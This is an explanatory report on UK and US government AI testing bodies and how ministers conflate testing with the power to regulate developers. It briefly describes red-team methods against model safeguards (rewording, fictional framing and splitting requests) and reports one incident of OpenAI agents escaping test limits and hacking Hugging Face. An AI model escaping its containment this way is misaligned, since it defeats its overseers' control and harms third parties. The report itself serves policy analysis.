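# Government AI testing bodies and the power to regulate: what each can do, and how the two are confused

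## What a testing body can do and what a regulator can do

A government AI testing body is a public organisation that evaluates AI models and reports what it finds. The United Kingdom opened the first state-backed one in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States, Japan and Singapore also had institutes by May 2024, according to *Safety first?* (2024), a commentary from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. These bodies focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and try to test them before release, which is called pre-deployment testing. A regulator is a public body with the legal power to impose duties on companies and enforce them. The European Union has combined the two roles. Most other governments with a testing body have not, and their ministers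 have often responded to legislators' calls for regulation by talking about testing.

On 16 July 2026, a member of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, said that AISI did important research but had no powers to compel companies to engage with it, and asked when AI regulation would come. According to Hansard's record of the debate, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that the government was already acting by building up British AI capability and relying on AISI's advice. She added that the government would legislate where it needed to and preferred rules specific to each sector.

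The member had asked for a date and about compulsion. AISI advises ministers on what a model can do, but its advice does not oblige a developer to hand the model over, wait, or fix anything. Sector rules are binding, but mainly on the hospitals, banks and employers that use a model, and the member's complaint was about the companies that build it.

### What an evaluation involves

The UK government has defined evaluations as systematic assessments of the properties of an AI system that are relevant to safety. Most of the work is testing capabilities and safeguards, and each kind of test needs a different kind of access.

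A capability test measures what a model can do for someone who knows how to use it. The testers write a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, give the model the tools it needs, repeat the task many times and count the successes. The AI Security Institute says it studies, among other things, how far AI systems can help with cyber attacks, conduct AI research on their own, make copies of themselves and manipulate people.

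Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as training it to refuse or adding filters that scan questions and answers. Evaluators test safeguards by acting as attackers. They reword a forbidden request, present it as fiction or split it into harmless-looking pieces, and record how much effort it takes to get the model to comply.

If a model refuses to discuss a dangerous pathogen, testers learn that a safeguard worked on that request, but not how much the model knows. A good capability test therefore needs a version with the refusals removed or weakened, which ordinary customers never get. A safeguard test needs the exact version and filters that the public will use. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that testers usually had less access than this. They could send prompts through an application programming interface (API), which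 connects outside software to a model, but could not inspect the training data, so they could not tell whether a model had solved a problem or had already seen the answer in training. Small later changes can also alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, so testers may learn little about the version a developer sells from the version it shows them.

Even with full access, testers can prove that a safeguard has a flaw with one successful attack, but two weeks of failed attacks show only that they didn't find one in that time. Testers also can't determine from a score how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it. Someone has to decide that, and the decision binds a company only if whoever makes it has some power over the company.

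### The powers, one by one

When people speak of "giving a body teeth", they group together several legal powers that a legislature can grant separately.

| Power | What it allows | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Making a company report facts | An electricity supplier must report a serious cyber attack within 24 hours |
| Compel access | Examining the product whether or not its maker agrees | A factory inspector enters a mill and checks the machines |
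| Publish findings | Telling the public without the company's consent | A food authority posts a restaurant's poor hygiene score |
| Set standards | Fixing rules that products must meet | A ministry caps the lead in drinking water |
| Attach conditions to release | Allowing a sale only on certain terms | A medicines regulator approves a drug for adults only |
| Delay or block release | Keeping a product off the market | The regulator refuses approval until the maker runs another trial |
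| Order a recall | Reversing a release | A transport authority makes a carmaker take back cars with faulty brakes |
| Fine | Punishing a breach with a financial penalty | A privacy regulator penalises a shop that was careless with card details |

In this report, access power means the power to obtain information and to compel access, and blocking power means the power to impose conditions, delays, bans and recalls.

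AISI publishes findings and contributes to standards in a limited way. The government promised in a news release of 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion, but nobody has to follow those standards while they are under discussion. AISI's access to models depends on agreement, whereas a body with an enforceable right to examine them would have less need to keep asking for access. The AI minister told Parliament in October that the government had spent the preceding weeks working with the developers and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The effort succeeded, and AISI's scientists were soon evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

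A right written into British law would also have limits. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British jurisdiction, as MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). To get round this, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes making access a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. That might work on a company that wants British customers, but it would not affect a model whose developer has already posted it online for anyone to download.

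One body can also have powers that another lacks. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament in late 2026, would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours and introduce tougher fines. It covers essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and managed IT providers. A water company could therefore face a penalty for hiding an attack that an AI model carried out, but the bill's reporting duty and fines would not change who decides whether to release that model.

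A regulator needs the ability to use its powers as well as the powers themselves. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech of 12 October, Narayan (2026) compared the government's task with the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for building expertise, because a regulator that cannot evaluate a model would be guessing when it blocked one. But British AI policy has followed the opposite order, building expertise before legislating. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year but, unlike the first four factory inspectors, it has no law to enforce on frontier models.

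### Two meanings of "statutory footing"

Campaigners and politicians sometimes call for a testing body to have a "statutory footing", meaning that it would exist under an act of the legislature. Such an act can do two different things.

An act can establish the testing body by giving it a name, a purpose, a budget and perhaps a board that ministers cannot dismiss at will. AISI has no such protection. The government created it in a policy paper by turning an existing task force into an institute, and it remains a research organisation inside a government department. Establishing it by an act would make it harder for a later minister to close or redirect it, but would not by itself change anything for developers.

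An act can also give the body powers over companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to have legal powers to demand models, training data and documents, to block releases and to take unsafe products off the market. A government can use a test result to warn hospitals and banks without having any power over the developer, so the institute went too far in arguing that testing is only meaningful when backed by approval powers, as it is for medicines. But without such powers, the developer decides what happens to the model.

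The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers. It says AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted source of technical judgement. This concern has some merit, since developers may show more to a scientist than to an inspector who can fine them, although a company legally required to give access has less choice about what it shows. Giving the enforcement powers to a separate regulator would address much of the concern, but the two bodies would have to work closely together.

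A promise to "put AISI on a statutory footing" could therefore mean the Tony Blair Institute's plan or the Ada Lovelace Institute's, and only one of these would noticeably affect developers. When a politician makes that promise, it is useful to ask which of the powers in the table the act would include.

### A test for conflation

Conflation, as the word is used here, means presenting the ability to test models as if it were the power to regulate those who make them. It is easy to allege and hard to pin down, because ministers mention testing bodies for all sorts of good reasons. A statement counts as conflation if all of the following are true:

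1. Someone is asking the government about rules for AI developers, or the government is announcing its rules.
2. The government cites the testing body in response.
3. The response implies a power that neither the testing body nor any other public body holds.

The words "nor any other public body" matter because another office may hold the power. In June 2026 the US government used existing legislation to cut off access to two models from the American developer Anthropic. The government's testing body did not need a blocking power for that to happen.

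The same two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, came up in a British parliamentary debate on national security on 16 June 2026. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a member of the Lords saying that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The member asked whether the government would legislate to let AISI delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. The minister answered that AISI had tested both models before launch, that the government had advised companies on their defences, and that sector regulators were best placed to manage the risks in their own fields.

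The exchange meets the test. The member had asked about rules, and the minister cited the testing body, AISI, which could not have stopped the launch. It seems that Britain's sector regulators could not have stopped it either. Five months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

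Nothing the minister said was false, and she never claimed that AISI could stop a launch. The advice to companies was also a real response to the risk. But the member's complaint was that the release had gone ahead despite the testing. Repeating that testing had taken place suggests a protection that the member had just said was missing. Some people do conclude that AISI provides that protection. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie's commentary addressed to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, responds to the argument that Britain needs no further layer of protection because AISI already provides it. Ritchie replies that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot compel it to.

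AISI's founding document fails the test by a wide margin. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a policy paper that ministers presented to Parliament in November 2023, announced the institute as a central part of the UK's response to advanced AI. It assigned the institute three functions: evaluating advanced systems, researching safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public on a voluntary basis. But it disclaimed nearly every power that a reader might have assumed the institute would have.

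"The Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation," the paper states. The institute would not be responsible for release decisions and would not designate any system as safe. Its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests or set conditions for deployment. It would depend on developers' goodwill for access to their systems. Leading companies had pledged to give the earlier task force priority access, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute. The paper also says that evaluations might miss the limits of what a model can do and might be unable to show that safeguards work.

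In its 2023 paper, the UK government said the state would first learn what advanced AI could do and what risks it carried, then use that understanding to inform the country's regulatory framework. Readers could object that this was too slow, but the paper made clear that AISI had no power to stop a release. In November 2026, three years after the institute opened, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety and governance of frontier AI.

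## The United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute as the answer to calls for regulation

British ministers decided how to regulate AI before frontier models were a political issue. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the decision to the years after the Brexit vote, especially to Boris Johnson's government, which wanted looser technology rules than the EU had. The 2021 national AI strategy left existing regulators to oversee the uses of AI within their remits. Ministers acknowledged in the strategy that those remits might overlap and that regulators might contradict one another.

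A white paper of March 2023 gave those regulators five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined them in its 2024 report *Governance of AI*. The principles had no statutory force, so regulators were to apply them using their existing powers. For example, the financial regulator could question a bank about a model that scored loan applications. But a company that trained a general-purpose model and sold access to it had no regulator for the safety of the model itself.

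ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, and many people began to worry about that omission. Rishi Sunak's government responded in November 2023 by hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and opening the institute, but it did not regulate the development of frontier models. In May 2024 the committee said it was concerned by suggestions that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to a notice on wired-gov, a site that republishes official announcements.

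### The bill that did not come

Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. By September, according to the Tony Blair Institute, press reports said the planned bill would make the companies' existing safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. In those commitments, made at a summit in Seoul that year, sixteen companies had pledged to assess the risks of their systems, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them and plan for what to do if a model crossed one. The Tony Blair Institute doubted that all of these pledges would translate into law. A pledge to set a threshold, for example, leaves the company to decide where the threshold lies.

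According to *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, the government repeated its promise to make AISI a statutory body when it responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a growth strategy published in January 2025. The next month the technology secretary renamed the institute. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament that did not mention the bill, Kyle (2025) said the new name fitted what the team had always done. He said the team worked with developers on risks to security and did not focus on free speech, bias or discrimination. These risks included the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, mount cyber attacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse.

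By May 2026 the bill had still not appeared. When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked in the Commons where it was, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government had a clear strategy and had delivered 75% of its action plan (Westminster Brief). Two weeks later, a member of the Lords complained that waiting had led to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

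Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that summer, gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. But on 6 December his Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against a law. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. He also rejected mandatory outside testing before public release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). Less than two and a half years after promising binding rules for frontier developers, Labour ministers were arguing that a British law could not restrain them.

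### What ministers were asked and how they answered

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use" by expert regulators. She did not answer yes or no. She also never mentioned AISI, so her reply is not conflation, which requires a minister to cite the testing body. The word "most" allows for exceptions. The frontier models that AISI tests are the most likely ones, and Clark did not say who should regulate them.

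By the following spring, ministers were citing AISI readily. Narayan was asked whether the government's modelling of frontier risks was adequate. His written answer of March 2026, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, described AISI's purpose but did not assess the modelling. The question was not about rules, so he did not confuse testing with regulation here either.

On 20 May an MP asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were enough for systems that might pose existential risks, and how he would introduce enforceable standards. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan listed the existing rules that applied where people used AI, a new power over chatbots and AISI's work on policy, then added that there were "some voluntary requirements on top of that". The word "requirements" makes these commitments sound firmer than they are, because a company can abandon them at any time. Narayan did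 distinguish them from the mandatory rules, which exist but don't impose the duties on developers that the MP wanted.

The clearest case of conflation is the exchange described above about delaying dangerous launches, from the Lords debate of 16 June. Earlier in that debate, a member had asked for AISI to draw up red lines for AI systems in Britain and for the government to put them in "the promised AI Bill". According to Hansard, the minister said that AISI had early access because developers respected it. On regulation, she said that the government was supporting existing regulators. This answer is a less clear case of conflation, because she treated testing and regulation as separate subjects. But she named nobody who could enforce a red line against a developer, and she did not mention the bill.

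Narayan was more careful when he gave evidence to MPs on 8 July, and did not claim that AISI had a power it lacked. According to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), he said that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, and that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He was arguing that cooperation was working well enough for now, though he may be wrong.

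At Labour's conference in the autumn, he gave a different reason for having no bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, AI that could surpass human abilities and escape human control. He said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He also said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

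Lawyers were unconvinced. John Buyers of CMS said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which develops an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK. Copyright law therefore seems to offer little protection against models trained abroad and sold in Britain, which are the ones AISI tests.

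### The government's case

The case for the British approach of regulating AI by sector is stronger than some of the answers ministers gave. The same model can draft a school newsletter, read an X-ray or help write malware, and the possible harm differs in each case. A health regulator understands the harm a wrong diagnosis can do and can set rules for the hospital that uses the model. A test of the model alone can't show whether a doctor will check its output. The Tony Blair Institute, which wanted a narrow law on frontier safety, still thought regulation by sector was sound and worth strengthening.

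It also thought the regulators needed more help. In 2024 many of them lacked the money, powers or expertise to deal with AI, and educational software had no regulator. The government had allocated £10 million to build up regulators' capabilities, compared with £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade. One would expect a government that relied on its regulators to control AI to give them a larger share.

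The second argument is that cooperation works. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help. AISI was also one of a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before launch, as the minister told the Lords in June. Ministers have reason to be cautious about a change that might make developers less open.

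Reynolds also argued that Britain relies on the most advanced American systems and should avoid measures that make them harder to get. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures only weakly support Reynolds's argument. The EU has a law on general-purpose models and Britain does not, yet the rates differ by four percentage points, and something other than a frontier AI law must account for the British delays.

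Finally, the government can reduce the damage from a dangerous model without regulating its developer. According to Narayan, civil servants in two pilot programmes used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. Narayan announced an urgent extension of the work in October. These repairs help against any attacker, including one using a downloadable model that a British law on model releases could not reach.

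### The Grok images

On 20 May 2026, Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's pre-release work had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that a number of those instances were illegal and that the government would enforce the law, according to Westminster Brief.

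AISI might have found the weakness in Grok's safeguards by testing them, but it could not have stopped the images because it had no power to make xAI fix the problem. It is also uncertain how much of xAI's work AISI saw. On the day Dodds spoke, Narayan said AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models. Seven weeks later, he listed the companies providing early access to their core models, and xAI was not among them. Kyle's description of AISI's remit included research on child sexual abuse but did not mention sexualised images of adults.

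Ofcom, the communications regulator, had the relevant powers. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can require platforms to deal with illegal content and can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom could therefore use these powers against X, Musk's social network, where users could post what Grok had made. The police could pursue people who made or shared illegal images.

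Chatbots outside social networks were harder to regulate. Narayan told MPs that the government had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring "unregulated chatbots" under rules on illegal content. By calling them unregulated, he conceded that regulation at the point of use had left a gap. In October he said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and to have stood up to "the richest man in the world" and seen the British position upheld.

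The episode supports the government's position more than Dodds acknowledged. British law gave the authorities powers over X and its users that AISI did not have over xAI. But the law did not prevent the images, and ministers needed new powers to cover some chatbots.

Grok was also a favourable case for regulating use, because the harm was an image that could itself be illegal, and Musk controlled both the chatbot's developer and a platform with many British users. Suppose instead that a criminal gang uses a model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital has a regulator, but the hospital is the victim, and the gang will ignore any rules about using AI responsibly. The developer could have strengthened the model's safeguards or delayed its release, but rules for hospitals do not require it to do either.

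### Seventeen days without early access

Within three months, the cooperation on which Narayan had based his argument was interrupted. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Restoring access took 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could then share models with AISI early without coming into conflict with the Trump administration. The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan told Parliament about talks that had ranged from a gathering of developers in Scotland to the United Nations in New York, but did not mention the interruption.

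Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, had already raised the problem with Narayan at the hearing of 8 July, observing that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks. According to the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Narayan replied that Britain should secure enough of what it could not make, find more than one supplier, and become good at things that other countries needed. He gave the example of 100,000 graphics processors that he had negotiated for Britain, and described talks with several rival chip companies. This advice is sensible for chips but does not help AISI much, because only Anthropic can supply an unreleased Anthropic model.

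In a report published the same week, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee similarly warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for technology, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The committee wanted a clearer strategy for technology sovereignty, meaning control over the technologies a country depends on. Such a strategy might reduce Washington's leverage, but it would not give AISI any authority over a developer.

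In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

A British access law might not have prevented the September interruption. American companies would have faced a legal demand from Britain and a request from the White House, and they might well have followed the request. But a legal duty would have given them grounds to refuse it, or at least a reason to ask for an exception. Because the arrangement was voluntary, they could stop sharing models without breaking any British rule.

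Narayan's message to developers in October shows how little authority he had over releases. He told them, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". A minister with the power to block a release could have told them what would happen if they went ahead anyway.

### A clause in the cyber bill

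On 19 October, a week after that appeal, the government proposed some compulsory measures in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI cyber security incidents occur and stopping them from happening again. Consultation with industry would follow, along with secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an act.

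Smith, who opposes the clause, describes much broader powers. Ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that did not comply. A developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model.

These descriptions are compatible, since investigators might need wide access to a model to find out why it caused an incident. If Smith is right about the scope, the clause would create a substantial access power over frontier developers. It is less clear that the clause would let anyone delay a launch, because a developer would normally become a supplier to an energy company only after releasing its model. That may be how Reynolds could reject compulsory testing before release seven weeks after his own government tabled the clause.

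Smith also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps a single day to examine it. That is a reasonable complaint about powers this broad. The government's choice is also odd because it had promised a bill on frontier AI in 2024, and a separate bill would have given Parliament months to debate the powers.

### Rival plans for a regulator

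In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute put forward a plan to address the gap between finding a risk and preventing it. It argued that AISI has world-class technical ability but relies on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the remedy as a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harms. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted AISI itself to have such powers.

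ControlAI's plan would still make AISI the regulator, but would give it far more to do. The plan has three licences. Developers would need a training licence for any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Data centres and cloud providers would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10^17 of these operations a second. A third licence would cover applications that other companies built on a licensed model, and approval would be automatic if the application did not significantly increase the model's capabilities. A board could order a model to be shut down.

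The thresholds would apply to more than the largest developers. A data centre running at 10^17 operations a second would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. Many facilities that needed a compute licence would therefore be too small to train a frontier model in any practical time. ControlAI would also prohibit some capabilities, including general intelligence beyond the human level and the ability to improve other AI systems. The first prohibition would require a test for general intelligence that could withstand a challenge in court.

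ControlAI's plan would prevent some work from starting, whereas the powers the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes mainly concern testing, release and what happens after release. A training licence would have little effect on a company that trains its models in California, but conditions on release could affect it if it wanted British customers.

Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. Unlike the 2023 principles, their proposal would apply to developers as well as to the use of AI. The regulator might, for instance, require a developer to keep dangerous capabilities under control and leave the developer to show how. This approach suits a technology that changes faster than Parliament can amend a licensing law. But a developer and a regulator can honestly disagree about whether a principle has been met, so the regulator would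 need staff who could judge the developer's evidence, many of whom AISI already has.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for an oversight body "with teeth" covering the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). This could include businesses that adapt or sell a model as well as the one that trained it. The wider remit would deal with some harms that a regulator of frontier models alone would miss, but it would also spread the body's staff across thousands of businesses.

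The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, seven of whose eleven members are Labour MPs, said in November that no single approach would be enough. It suggested combining targeted regulation with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation that AISI's work had depended on, but said cooperation could not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagreed about safety. It concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

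Cavanaugh and Camilleri would leave AISI without regulatory powers and make it less dependent on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of independent AI testers using Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, which several other national institutes already use. AISI could help set requirements for testers working on critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify the firms that met them. The government could then create demand for certified testing through its purchasing. This would give AISI influence over companies that wanted public contracts, but not over developers willing to go without them.

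Any plan for compulsory testing would also have to define what a developer must submit. eWEEK notes that a law could cover the base model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. A model that passes a test when it can only answer questions may behave very differently once it can act on a live network.

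## The United States: voluntary testing agreements and the bills that would add powers

The United States had a compulsory rule for frontier developers before it had any testing agreements. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, classes this one as applying primarily to the government. But one part of it required developers to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which ControlAI wants Britain to require a licence. The reports had to cover how the company protected the model from theft and how the model had done in safety tests. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president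 direct private industry for national defence.

This access power was limited. Officials could learn of a worrying test result, but the order gave them no way to stop the model's release. The power also did not belong to a testing body. At about the same time, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Like its British counterpart, the institute had to rely on developers' consent.

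Opponents disputed the use of a national defence law. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024) announced a suit for records that might explain why the administration had invoked emergency powers, and described AI as "a reality, not an emergency". Whatever its legal merits, the rule depended on an executive order that a later president could revoke. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

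The government dropped the rule requiring companies to report but kept the institute, which could only ask for their cooperation. The institute survived because the Commerce Department could run it without the order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), he presented the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security".

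CAISI's independence is weak too. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, gave up his Anthropic shares to become its director. He lost the job after four days, when White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company, which had refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons. CAISI will struggle to judge Anthropic's models impartially if its director's job depends on the White House's view of the company.

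### How the testing agreements work

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, a strategy published in July 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the expansion a sharp change for a White House that had prioritized rapid innovation.

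NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which CAISI can evaluate models before release, test them again afterwards and do joint research with the developers. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which a good capability test requires. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which matters for weapons research because a realistic question or a correct answer may itself be secret.

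By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that developers had still not released. That is a lot for a small office, and it shows that companies will share sensitive material without a legal order. The number of evaluations is weaker evidence about safety. SecureWorld argues that CAISI's credibility will depend on whether its assessments change what companies release, which the number doesn't measure.

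CAISI has no legal means to make a company cooperate. SecureWorld wrote that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, but Meta was not among the five companies it named. A developer's consent matters less once its model is public. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI and AISI published in July, covers a Chinese model. One of its tests measured how often models could turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Testers can use such an assessment to warn defenders about a model already in use, but it comes too late to influence the release.

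Companies have their own reasons to sign. They get a single point of contact in government and a chance to shape what officials mean by a safe model. Ronald Lewis, of the security company Black Duck, told SecureWorld that taking part signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products. The tests can still be useful, but these motives suggest that companies will be keenest on the kinds of testing that help them commercially.

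The public can see little of the arrangement. A government web page with details of the new agreements disappeared after the May announcement, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The link later led to CAISI's general website, and neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why.

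CAISI's budget is small for the job. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AISI, in a much smaller country, receives £66 million a year. With so little money, CAISI would have to choose which models to test and how deeply even if Congress gave it the right to examine all of them.

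### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In early May, newspapers reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted the idea. Later that month, the White House invited leading AI executives to the signing of an order, then abruptly postponed it. On 2 June, Trump signed an order in which the review was voluntary. It was nearly identical to the version he had shelved, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

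The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, decides after consulting other officials, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyber attacks. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" together, who receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

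Under the order, the window ends when the developer plans to give the model to the trusted partners, which could be well before public release. Many accounts instead describe it as the 30 days before public release. Because the order sets 30 days as a maximum, a developer could offer the government a week and still be within the scheme.

These details make more sense if the window is meant to give defenders a head start. In the order, Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. A bank that can use a powerful model before criminals can may find and fix its weaknesses first. That is a worthwhile aim, but it is different from deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at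 helping to design a pathogen would not meet it.

The order does not name CAISI. The treasury, defence and homeland security departments lead the work, and the commerce secretary has a consulting role through NIST's director. The government's main AI testing body therefore has no guaranteed part in the main federal scheme for testing AI before release.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Because this disclaimer is clear, the order is not an example of conflation under the test set out earlier. The disclaimer only prevents officials from citing that section as the legal basis for a licence. Another section preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws, and within weeks the Commerce Department had used one of those laws, on export control, to restrict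 access to two Anthropic models.

### A framework that only participants may read

The framework was due by 1 August. Two days later a White House official said it was complete but gave no details of its contents, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the June order made the benchmark and the threshold secret but did not classify the framework itself. The official replied that the government did not have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

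On 4 August, staff from more than a dozen companies went to the White House to go over the document. Three people familiar with the discussions said that there was no plan to publish it and that only participating companies would get the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so "complete" may not have meant final.

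Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the framework would exempt open models, which anyone can download and modify. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds alone. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies, so testing before release matters more for open models. But there is a competitive argument for the exemption. Chinese developers publish strong open models and would not wait for an American review, so a delay would hold back their American rivals.

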